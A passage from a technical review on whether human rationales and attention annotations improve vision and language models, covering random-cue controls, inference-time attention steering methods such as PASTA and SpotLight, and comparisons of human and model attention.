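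A comparison with a model trained only on labels is still needed, because wrong annotations can do harm. With random annotations, VisFIS trains a model to answer from regions that often lack the evidence. On the dataset with human annotations, Ying and colleagues found that random annotations lowered out-of-distribution accuracy to 27.5 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for labels only and 31.2 percent with human annotations. The human annotations therefore improved accuracy by 2.4 points over labels only, and their 3.7-point lead over random annotations overstates their value.

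### Self-critical reasoning

Doubts about human annotations arose in visual question answering, where models often guess from the question alone. About 40 percent of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can answer many of them without using the picture. Such guessing scores poorly on the VQA-CP dataset, because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. The papers on HINT, which ranks image regions by human importance, and on a related method called SCR (self-critical reasoning) both reported large gains on this dataset.

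Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, designed SCR for models that focus on the right object and still answer wrongly. In their example, the question is what a man is eating. The model answers "hot dog", a more common answer in training, although the region with the most influence on that answer shows a banana. Like HINT, SCR uses summed gradients to measure the sensitivity S(a, v) of answer a to region v. It then applies two losses:

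1. The first loss uses a set of six objects that a person would probably consult. At least one of them should influence the correct answer as much as any object outside the set does, and the loss is the total shortfall of the object that comes closest.
2. The second loss takes that object, v*, and up to five wrong answers that the model rates above the correct one. For each wrong answer a, it adds w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(correct answer, v*)). The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

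Suppose the sensitivity of "banana" is 0.4 to the banana and 0.5 to the table, which is outside the set. The first loss is then 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the sensitivity of "hot dog" to the banana is 0.7 and its weight is 0.8, the second loss is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.24.

Wu and Mooney chose the six objects in three ways. Accuracy on the shifted test was 49.1 percent with human attention maps, 49.5 percent with objects named in people's written explanations, and 48.5 percent with objects named in the question or its answer. The last version used no annotation beyond the ordinary training data, so the attention maps and written explanations added at most one percentage point.

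### Irrelevant cues with the same gains

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing controls for both methods. They fine-tuned a trained model with human attention maps for HINT and with written explanations for SCR, and averaged five runs. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each region's human importance score from 1, so 0.9 became 0.1. For random cues, they drew scores between 0 and 1, either once or on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent on the shifted test and on VQAv2, a dataset whose common answers are the same in training and test.

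| Cues | HINT, shifted | SCR, shifted | HINT, unshifted | SCR, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

HINT gained 7.9 points on the shifted test with irrelevant cues, compared with 8.1 with human cues. SCR did as well with irrelevant cues as with human cues. None of the differences between versions of the same method on this test was statistically significant.

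The human cues changed which questions the model got right, but the changes cancelled out in the average. HINT with human cues and a control version were either both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92 percent of test questions. The control versions agreed with each other more often, on 94 to 97 percent.

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation. The penalty disrupts what the model has learned about common answers, which helps when those answers change and hurts otherwise. Consistent with this, accuracy on the shifted dataset's training questions fell from 84.0 percent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR, and accuracy on the unshifted test fell too. The control results are much stronger evidence than the drop in training accuracy, which is weak evidence because a model that had switched from guessing to using the picture could also lose accuracy where guessing worked.

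They also tested the explanation directly, with a penalty that uses no image regions at all:

total loss = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the classification loss for models that score each possible answer separately, and p is the list of scores. The second term trains the model to give every answer, including the correct one, a score of zero. With λ = 1 and this penalty applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, accuracy on the shifted test reached 48.9 percent, about the same as with SCR.

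This penalty contains no information about which answer is right. If an answer's target score is t, the sum of the two terms is lowest when the predicted score p is t/2, so a model that fitted them perfectly would halve every score and leave the order of the answers unchanged. The gain therefore probably comes from the disruption during training.

Human cues slightly improved the models' use of the image. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the most influential region for a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. This happened for 29.8 percent of correct answers with HINT and 19.8 percent with SCR, more often than in the control versions. But the improvement did not increase accuracy, and most correct answers still depended mainly on other regions.

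### When the marked evidence is missing from the input

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argued that such experiments could not show how much human cues help. If the object detector mistakes a cow for a dog, an annotation that marks the cow directs the model to a description of a dog. The guided model then trains on partly wrong cues, so it differs less from the control model.

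To see how often this happens, Reich and Schultz replaced the usual numerical descriptions with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, which let them check the content. They used GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from detailed lists of the objects in each picture. Only 30 percent of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information. Researchers usually match annotations to detected objects by location alone. That method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with only 2.6 when the content also had to match.

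Reich and Schultz then added the missing objects to the training inputs and corrected the wrong ones. They also picked out the test questions whose inputs were already complete, about a quarter of the total. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained on the out-of-distribution questions in this subset, compared with an unguided model trained on the same inputs.

| Method | Original training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
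|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Attention supervision | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

Every method gained more with corrected inputs, including attention supervision, which Ying and colleagues had abandoned after early experiments. Correcting the inputs also raised the unguided model's accuracy from 55.9 to 62.5 percent, a larger gain than any of the methods produced.

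Reich and Schultz did not repeat the controls with random or irrelevant cues. Their closest test compared cues matched by content with less accurate cues matched by location, both on corrected inputs. Content matching raised accuracy by 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention supervision, but by only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. Cue quality therefore mattered least for HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues had tested.

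The benefit was also inconsistent on the dataset with human attention maps, where the object lists cover only 80 kinds of object and the questions often require common sense. GQA's relevance marks come from the program that generated its questions. The reply therefore makes a good case that accurate cues can help when the input contains the evidence, but it does not rule out regularisation as the explanation for the earlier 8-point gains.

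### Shuffled explanations in language inference

Stacey and colleagues ran a similar control on natural language inference and got a different result. For the sentence pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while it swims, so the training loss directs attention to "dog", "swims" and "sleeping". Stacey and colleagues supervised three attention heads in BERT's last layer, trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs, and averaged results over 25 random seeds.

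The control used target weights shuffled among the words of each sentence. The table gives percent accuracy on SNLI (the source of the training data), SNLI's harder examples, and the two parts of MNLI.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI, hard examples | MNLI, mismatched | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.8 | 79.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| Shuffled targets | 89.5 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Human explanations | 90.2 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 73.2 |

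The shuffled targets lowered accuracy on all four tests, so a general benefit of the penalty cannot explain the gain from human explanations. Shuffling within each sentence leaves each sentence's share of the target unchanged, so the gain must have depended on which words the targets favoured, not just on a better balance of attention between the sentences. That balance did change when Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads, with the share of attention on the first sentence and its end marker rising from 23 to 51 percent.

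The gains are small, 0.4 points on SNLI and 0.8 to 0.9 on the other tests, but they are credible because they come from runs with 25 random seeds. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on HANS, where common word-matching shortcuts fail, but did not improve on ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models.

### Random words in sentiment, hate speech and stance detection

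Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa to classify the sentiment of long film reviews and of short excerpts, to detect hate speech, and to decide whether a comment supports or opposes a topic. They used training sets of 100, 200 and 500 examples as well as the full datasets, and tested the models on both familiar and new sources. As a control, they marked as many random tokens in each text as the annotator had, avoiding the annotator's choices where possible.

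The table shows F1 scores for BERT trained on long film reviews, with three seeds per setting. The guided scores are averages over the five losses that Herrewijnen and colleagues compared.

| Training reviews | Film reviews, labels only | Random tokens | Human rationales | Yelp, labels only | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
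| 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Random tokens produced most of the improvement with 200 or 500 reviews, and there was hardly any improvement with the full dataset. Human rationales usually scored a point or two higher than random tokens, but results in individual settings varied by far more. For instance, with 500 reviews and absolute error, random tokens scored 0.92 on film reviews and human rationales scored 0.81.

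The other tasks provide less evidence. The stance test has only 21 texts from the familiar source. The published BERT scores for familiar hate speech are identical to those for the short film excerpts, which must be a mistake. Many DeBERTa scores are also identical for human and random tokens, including the standard deviations, and separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such matches.

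Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method, to check whether the models' reliance on words had changed. SHAP estimates each word's contribution from how the output changes when different combinations of words are present. On the short excerpts, training with absolute error on the full dataset raised agreement between BERT's attention and the rationales from 0.49 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between the SHAP scores and the rationales went from 0.64 to 0.61. This matches what Ferreira and colleagues found with other attribution methods.

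Herrewijnen and colleagues trained models on film reviews with shuffled labels to find out how random attention targets could help. Nothing in a review predicts a shuffled label, so a model can lower its training loss only by memorising. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models with attention supervision did not converge, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the tokens were chosen by people or at random. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that attention supervision mostly helps by adding noise that hinders memorisation. The kind of penalty still matters, because one that spread attention evenly over all tokens performed about as well as no penalty.

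### Planted punctuation

Human rationales had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered 25, 50 or 75 percent of 500 film reviews. In altered positive reviews, every full stop and question mark became an exclamation mark. In altered negative reviews, every full stop and exclamation mark became a question mark. They tested the models on reviews with the same cue, reviews with the cue flipped and unaltered reviews.

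With 25 percent of the reviews altered, unguided BERT had an F1 score of 1.00 when the cue was correct and 0.07 when it was flipped. Unguided DeBERTa scored 0.95 and 0.51. The table shows the flipped-cue scores with attention supervision.

| Loss | BERT, random tokens | BERT, human rationales | DeBERTa, random tokens | DeBERTa, human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
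| Squared error | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Order loss | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Attention mass | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The best result for BERT, 0.27 with squared error and human rationales, is three times the score with random tokens. It is still far below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing, so its predictions still followed the punctuation in most reviews. When half the reviews were altered, the same combination scored only 0.07. DeBERTa's scores had standard deviations of up to 0.34 across seeds, so even the gap between 0.52 and 0.73 may be due to chance.

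The results on unaltered reviews are better evidence that human rationales help. When 75 percent of the training reviews were altered, BERT scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews without guidance. With squared error loss, it scored 0.57 when guided by random tokens and 0.83 when guided by human rationales. Human rationales also did better than random tokens with every other loss except order loss, where the two were about equal. But DeBERTa gained about as much from random tokens as from human rationales on this test.

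Herrewijnen and colleagues never chose exclamation or question marks as random tokens, so neither set of targets favoured the cue. Human rationales must have helped by marking the words that express an opinion. The targets did not rule out the punctuation either, because the softmax conversion still gives each unmarked token a target about 37 percent as large as a marked token's. This may be one reason BERT kept using the cue. In the experiments where half the reviews were altered, a larger λ improved the flipped-cue scores when the model trained on human rationales.

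This test also weakens the conclusion from the SHAP scores. When BERT's score on unaltered reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83, the agreement between SHAP and the rationales rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Unchanged agreement in the other experiments therefore doesn't prove that the models' reliance stayed the same.

### Why the controls disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of training data. Random tokens helped BERT when it had only a few hundred reviews and was prone to memorising them. Overfitting is a smaller problem with 550,000 sentence pairs, so a meaningless penalty has less to correct and can do harm by interfering with useful attention. The film review results are consistent with this explanation, since random tokens no longer helped with the full dataset.

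The results also depend on the test. On the shifted question-answering test, anything that weakens a model's preference for common answers raises its score, so even absurd cues can help. Such disruption does not help on SNLI's ordinary test, where a penalty has to make the model better at the task to raise its score, and only the penalty based on human explanations did so.

Human rationales can also add little when a model can learn the same thing from the labels alone. In ordinary film reviews, words such as "terrible" predict the label well enough for a model to learn them this way. Planted punctuation is a simpler cue that also predicts the label, so training on the labels alone no longer favours the opinion words. The rationales then supply information the model would not otherwise use.

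Finally, the losses differ in how far they constrain the model. If a classifier can match any target in its top layer while its lower layers stay the same, neither a random target nor a human one will much change what it learns. This would explain why the two often performed alike in attention supervision, and it fits the gains that Ferreira and colleagues saw without greater reliance on the marked words. VisFIS changes the input, so the model cannot satisfy its objectives by rearranging attention. With that method, random marks clearly hurt performance and accurate ones brought the largest gains.

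These explanations are compatible, but none of the studies varied the amount of data, the shift and the loss together to see which matters most. An engineer can easily run the control on a particular dataset, because it needs no annotation beyond the rationales already collected. The control should have its own search for λ, since a value chosen for human rationales may be too strong or too weak for random ones.

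## Steering attention at inference time

Training with rationales changes a model's parameters, which can raise accuracy by reducing overfitting even if the model uses the evidence no better than before. Steering removes this ambiguity because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Engineers change the attention weights while the model processes a prompt, then compare the answer with the one the model gives without the change. Since nothing else differs, the change in attention must have caused any change in the answer. But an improved answer doesn't prove that poor attention caused the original mistake, because extra emphasis can also compensate for some other weakness.

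### How PASTA emphasises marked text

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets users mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a factor α, set to 0.01, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one again.

Suppose four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the user has marked the second. Multiplying the other weights by 0.01 leaves 0.001, 0.2, 0.003 and 0.004, which add up to 0.208. Dividing by this total raises the marked token's weight to about 0.96. Even a marked token that started at 0.01 would end up at about 0.50.

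Applying such a strong change to every attention head does harm. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues did this to LLaMA-7B, it became worse at answering in JSON, a structured data format, than it was without steering. They therefore steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by the results, and kept only those near the top for every task. A top-400 cutoff left 53 of the model's 1,024 heads. This search takes about four million runs, but only has to be done once per model.

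The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy in percent. For "other tasks", the researchers chose the heads without using the task in question.

| Task | No emphasis | Asterisks around the marked text | PASTA, heads from other tasks | PASTA, heads from all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person's occupation | 87.4 | 90.6 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Prefer a new fact to an old one | 58.5 | 57.7 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
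| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | 71.8 | 39.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Answer in valid JSON | 60.0 | 18.6 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Give the right occupation in that JSON | 54.9 | 12.7 | 49.1 | 85.1 |

The occupation task comes closest to using a human rationale, because the marked text is the biography's first sentence, which mentions the occupation. In the second task, the "new facts" are false, such as a claim that a basketball player plays baseball, so a high score shows that the model accepts what the prompt emphasises, not that it judges the evidence well.

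Strong steering can improve JSON formatting while making answers less accurate. When the steered heads were selected using other tasks, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often but gave the right occupation less often. With heads selected using all tasks, GPT-J, the other model in the study, increased its valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 percent, but its correct answers fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent. Steering more heads also made the text less fluent. Zhang, Singh and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads and never setting α to zero, which would remove all of those heads' attention to the unmarked text.

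### Gentler and faster methods

Later methods mostly avoid the search for heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which steers every head but intervenes only when the marked text receives less than a target share of attention, set at 10 percent. If the marked text receives 2 percent, SpotLight multiplies that text's attention weights by five, which raises its share to about 9 percent after rescaling. SpotLight would change nothing in the four-token example, because the marked token already receives 20 percent.

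Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduce InstaBoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The method multiplies the marked weights by the same factor in every head. A factor of five would raise the marked token's weight in the example from 0.20 to 0.56.

They also analyse the side effects in a simplified model of a transformer, where rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. If one rule of each kind applies with equal weight, a factor of five reduces the competing rule's share from a half to a sixth. Text that contradicts the instruction must then be three times as strong to override it. But other text that the model needs for its answer loses just as much influence. In one example, the model had to define art in a sad voice. With SpotLight's target raised to 40 percent, it wrote about being sad and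 never defined art.

PASTA is also slow. It edits the full table of attention weights, but FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, saves memory by never storing that table. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which edits the key vectors before the model computes attention. SEKA learns how a passage's keys shift when the question makes that passage relevant, then strengthens the corresponding part of each marked token's key. This adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 for PASTA, and Li, Niu and colleagues report better results on the standard steering tasks.

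DIRECTER, the method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), adjusts the strength of steering at each step to protect the quality of the text. VGA applies inference-time steering to models that take images as input.

### Following instructions and using evidence

Steering helps most reliably when the marked text is an instruction about style. Guardieiro and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3 8B, and the table gives the share of successful answers for three types of task.

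| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 |
| InstaBoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 |

No method improved question answering, where the margin of error is 0.07. InstaBoost did not reduce performance, but its tuning range included a factor of 1, which leaves attention unchanged. The marked text was again the instruction, which can specify how to answer but contains little evidence about which answer is right.

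In HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Venkateswaran and Contractor steered the attention of seven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, toward those facts. On average, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 50.4 to 54.7 percent with SpotLight and to 51.7 percent with PASTA. SpotLight's gain was larger on an instruction-following test, where models followed every instruction in 50.7 percent of prompts, up from 43.0 percent.

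The HotpotQA result is good evidence that emphasising the right facts can improve answers without retraining. However, the emphasised facts came from the dataset's list of supporting facts, which users with a new question would not have. Venkateswaran and Contractor also leave the effect of emphasising unimportant text to future work, so their study has no equivalent of a random-annotation control.

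### Steering a chain of reasoning

Emphasising the same text throughout suits a short answer, but in a long chain of reasoning the relevant text changes from step to step. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) introduces ATAR, a method that selects the text to emphasise automatically. The model alternates between writing one step of a plan and carrying it out. ATAR emphasises the question while the model plans, and both the question and the current plan step while the model carries that step out.

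ATAR steers attention more strongly when the model assigned low probabilities to its recent tokens. It divides a base strength by the harmonic mean of those probabilities. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is about 0.25, so a single low-probability token raises the steering to about four times the base strength.

Across six benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and other reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.9 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 56.5 percent with ATAR's planning format alone and 60.3 percent with the format and steering together. Phi-4-mini averaged 62.4, 59.6 and 66.6 percent under the same three conditions. Steering therefore added 7.0 points to Phi-4-mini's score, but 2.8 of them only offset the drop caused by the planning format.

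The choice of target also matters. The table shows percent accuracy on AQuA, which consists of algebra questions, and on T4D, which asks which action would be useful given what the characters in a story believe.

| Method | Llama, AQuA | Llama, T4D | Phi, AQuA | Phi, T4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 50.8 | 26.8 | 61.8 | 39.5 |
| Steering to the plan step only | 40.9 | 26.1 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
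| Regular summaries, no steering | 46.1 | 39.8 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| ATAR | 55.5 | 40.0 | 68.5 | 49.5 |

Emphasising the plan step without the question lowered accuracy on AQuA by about ten points or more in both models, so extra emphasis does not help in itself.

Despite the method's name, these experiments provide limited evidence about attention weights, because the main version of ATAR does not edit them. It uses a tool called SPA, which runs the model a second time with the emphasised text masked and then adjusts the output probabilities to give that text more influence. Zhang, Tian and Zhang also tried PASTA, which edits the weights, on an older LLaMA model. Accuracy rose from 24.2 to 26.5 percent on mathematics tasks and from 57.6 to 60.4 percent on common-sense tasks, but part of these gains may come from the planning format.

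Models still make many errors when they attend to the right text. Among 300 wrong answers with ATAR, 42 percent came from faulty inferences, 30 percent from misunderstanding the problem and 21.5 percent from calculation mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Phi-4-mini scored 62.6 percent with ATAR, while a version trained specifically to reason scored 87.8 percent. Steering helped larger models less, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained an average of 2.3 points over ordinary reasoning.

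### Removing irrelevant text instead

Someone who knows which text matters can delete the rest before the model reads it. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose attention weights users cannot access. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding irrelevant information to maths problems cut the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7 to 13.0 percent in the worst case, and models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 points. Deleting exactly the added text would restore the original problems and undo the whole loss. The added text is hard to find, though, because the most damaging additions were quantities belonging to related people or things.

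Attention offers a clue, but an unreliable one. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models put much more attention on distracting text when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention causes the errors, since a confusing problem could cause both.

Few studies directly compare steering with deleting the unmarked text. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with unmodified models and PASTA, but not with models that received only the two relevant HotpotQA paragraphs. Deletion would probably be hard to outperform on that task because the marks were accurate. Steering is safer when the marks are incomplete, since the unmarked text stays in the prompt.

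The closest test is the row of the ATAR table in which the model regularly summarized its own reasoning. ATAR did better than summarizing in all four cases, though by only 0.2 points in one. Zhang, Tian and Zhang suggest that summaries lose details that later steps need. Rewriting a prompt could also lose needed details, but they did not test that.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, silence a single word of the prompt without deleting it:

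1. The model writes a full response.
2. For each word in the prompt, the method measures how much deleting that word would change the probability of this response.
3. Starting with the most influential word, it asks the model whether the response depends on that word, and stops at the first "no".
4. It sets that word's key and value vectors to zero in every layer, and the model answers again.

The silenced word still takes up some attention but passes on no information directly. Later words in the prompt may already contain information from it. Silencing a word, unlike deleting it, leaves every other word in its original position. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

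| Silenced word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| A random candidate | 73.5 | 84.2 |
| The most influential word | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| The most influential word judged necessary | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| The most influential word judged irrelevant | 81.2 | 87.8 |

The random control makes this stronger evidence than most steering studies provide. The most influential word is often a number that the calculation needs, so influence alone is a bad guide to what to remove. Attention alone is no better, since silencing the 5 percent of prompt tokens with the most attention lowered average accuracy in all four models tested.

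The full method raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Most of the silenced words were connectives, pronouns and similar small words. Jiang and colleagues caution that their prompt encourages the model to call such words irrelevant, and that a gain from silencing a word does not prove the word had no meaning for the problem.

### A target taken from normal reasoning

In that method, the model judges what is irrelevant, not a person. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, which uses no relevance judgments. RADAR is meant for reasoning models that keep rechecking a finished answer or repeat the same text until they run out of space. It steers the model's attention toward the pattern the same model shows when it reasons normally.

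RADAR tracks how attention divides between the prompt and the text generated so far, and whether words that occur in both receive similar shares of attention in each. A small classifier uses these measurements to estimate whether the model is answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or looping. People reviewed the labels for the classifier's training examples but did not mark any relevant words.

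When the classifier detects one of the two harmful states, RADAR rescales the attention weights in selected layers. Suppose normal responses of the same length put 30 percent of attention on the prompt, but a layer puts 10 percent there. RADAR multiplies the prompt's weights by 3 and the generated text's weights by 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78. It also reduces attention to words in the generated text that receive a larger share of attention there than in the prompt.

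Across five models, RADAR lowered the share of responses that ended in a loop from 37.0 to 27.2 percent on prompts designed to cause loops. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5 to 71.5 percent. Judging by the percentages, though, each model was tested on only about 125 of these questions, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

On one model, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared RADAR with two other approaches. The table gives percentages.

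| Method | Responses ending in a loop | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| RADAR | 40.0 | 65.6 |
| Steering other internal activations | 37.3 | 66.4 |
| Blocking repeated three-token sequences | 0.0 | 58.4 |

A useful attention target therefore doesn't have to come from people, at least for preventing loops. Steering other activations worked about as well as editing attention. The comparison also didn't include random changes in attention of similar size, which might interrupt some loops too.

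Normal attention is a suitable target for correcting looping because the model usually reasons without looping, but it would not help remove a shortcut that the model uses all the time. For example, if a classifier normally recognises cows by the grass around them, restoring its normal attention would restore its reliance on the grass.

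## Comparisons of human and model attention

In observational studies, researchers compare a model's unmodified attention with people's to see whether closer agreement is associated with better answers. They can compare across models, to see whether the more accurate ones match people more closely, or across questions within one model, to see whether it answers better when its attention is more human-like. The two comparisons can give opposite results.

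### Measuring agreement

The most common measure is rank correlation. Das and colleagues had participants sharpen blurred pictures to answer questions. They reduced every human and model attention map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the 196 cells by attention, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the human and model rankings. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

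Suppose a picture is divided into four cells, and a person's attention to them is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) while a model's is (0.40, 0.45, 0.05, 0.10). The person's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model's are 2, 1, 4, 3. The two ranks differ by one in every cell, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.6. It depends only on the order of the weights, so a model with weights of (0.251, 0.252, 0.248, 0.249) would also have a correlation of 0.6, although its attention is almost uniform.

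Other measures quantify how much attention falls in particular places. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) rescaled each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged it inside the box around a relevant object. A score of 2 means attention inside the box is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean for the whole picture. Averaging the rescaled map at the points where people's eyes rested measures overlap with fixations. Attention mass is the share of all attention that falls in a region, so a large region can score well even if attention is uniform.

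People don't all look at the same places, so researchers use the average agreement between people as a ceiling for model scores. Das and colleagues found a ceiling of 0.623. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people's eye movements on a much finer grid and found ceilings of 0.272 and 0.248 for two tasks. A model correlation of 0.24 would therefore be far below the human level in the older study but close to it in the newer one.

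A model can also score well by favouring the middle of the picture, where people tend to look. Das and colleagues tested a program that predicts where people look when they have no task. Although the program ignores the question, its correlation with the human maps was 0.497, about twice that of the question-answering models. When they excluded human maps that correlated positively with the centre, the program's score fell to −0.063, below that of every question-answering model.

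Even without a preference for the centre of the picture, much of where people look depends on the picture rather than the question. Chen and colleagues compared the gaze maps of people who answered different questions about the same picture. The correlation between the maps fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as viewers moved on to the objects their question was about.

### Early comparisons in visual question answering

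In 2016, Das and colleagues compared attention maps from two models with human maps. The model with 58.9 percent accuracy had a correlation of 0.249 with the human maps. The other, with 62.1 percent accuracy, produced three maps with correlations of 0.246, 0.256 and 0.264. Das and colleagues suggested that models might be becoming slightly more human-like as they improved, but two models and such small differences can't establish a trend.

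Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read questions and then looked at the pictures, covering 3,990 question-picture pairs. They compared this gaze with the attention of five models that had done well in annual competitions, averaging nine training runs of each. Two of the models are versions of MCAN, a transformer, one dividing the picture into a grid and the other into detected objects.

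| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Rank correlation, picture | Rank correlation, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.2 | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, objects | 67.2 | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.0 | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.9 | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.1 | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The most accurate model matched people's gaze on the picture least closely. Across all five models, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement with people is 0 for pictures and −0.2 for questions, so agreement did not predict which model was more accurate.

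Within each of the five models, however, answers were more likely to be correct when the model's attention to the question's words was closer to that of human readers. Similarity to human attention on the picture also predicted correct answers for the grid version of MCAN and for BAN. The evidence for Pythia was weaker, with a test statistic of 1.83, which is significant only in a one-sided test.

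Sood and colleagues concluded that making models read questions more as people do would improve the models' accuracy. Their data do not establish this, because a short, plain question may be easier both to read in a human-like way and to answer. They also report test statistics but not effect sizes, and with thousands of questions even a small effect can be statistically significant. For MCAN, they could compare only the attention in its final step, after earlier layers had mixed information between the words.

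### Accuracy and agreement in image classifiers

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, testing 84 networks trained on ImageNet against three sets of human data on where people find the important features of a picture and how they use them to recognise the object. The more accurate networks were less aligned with people, and alignment was steadily falling among the best networks of the time.

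ImageNet accuracy also rewards shortcuts such as background textures, so this trade-off does not show whether agreement with people helps on new data.

Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, a training routine that moves a network's strategies towards the human data. It improved both alignment and accuracy, so the two need not conflict. This is better evidence for alignment than comparing existing networks, because the researchers changed the training. But crediting the accuracy gain to the human data would also require a control with shuffled maps.

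Later work has not overturned the trade-off, but it has identified other influences on alignment. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same pattern across three datasets, including the ClickMe collection of human importance maps, but it repeats the earlier analysis and so is not independent confirmation. Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 eye-tracking study by Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, who found that vision transformers trained without labels attended much as people do, while those with ordinary training on labels did not.

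### People and vision-language models

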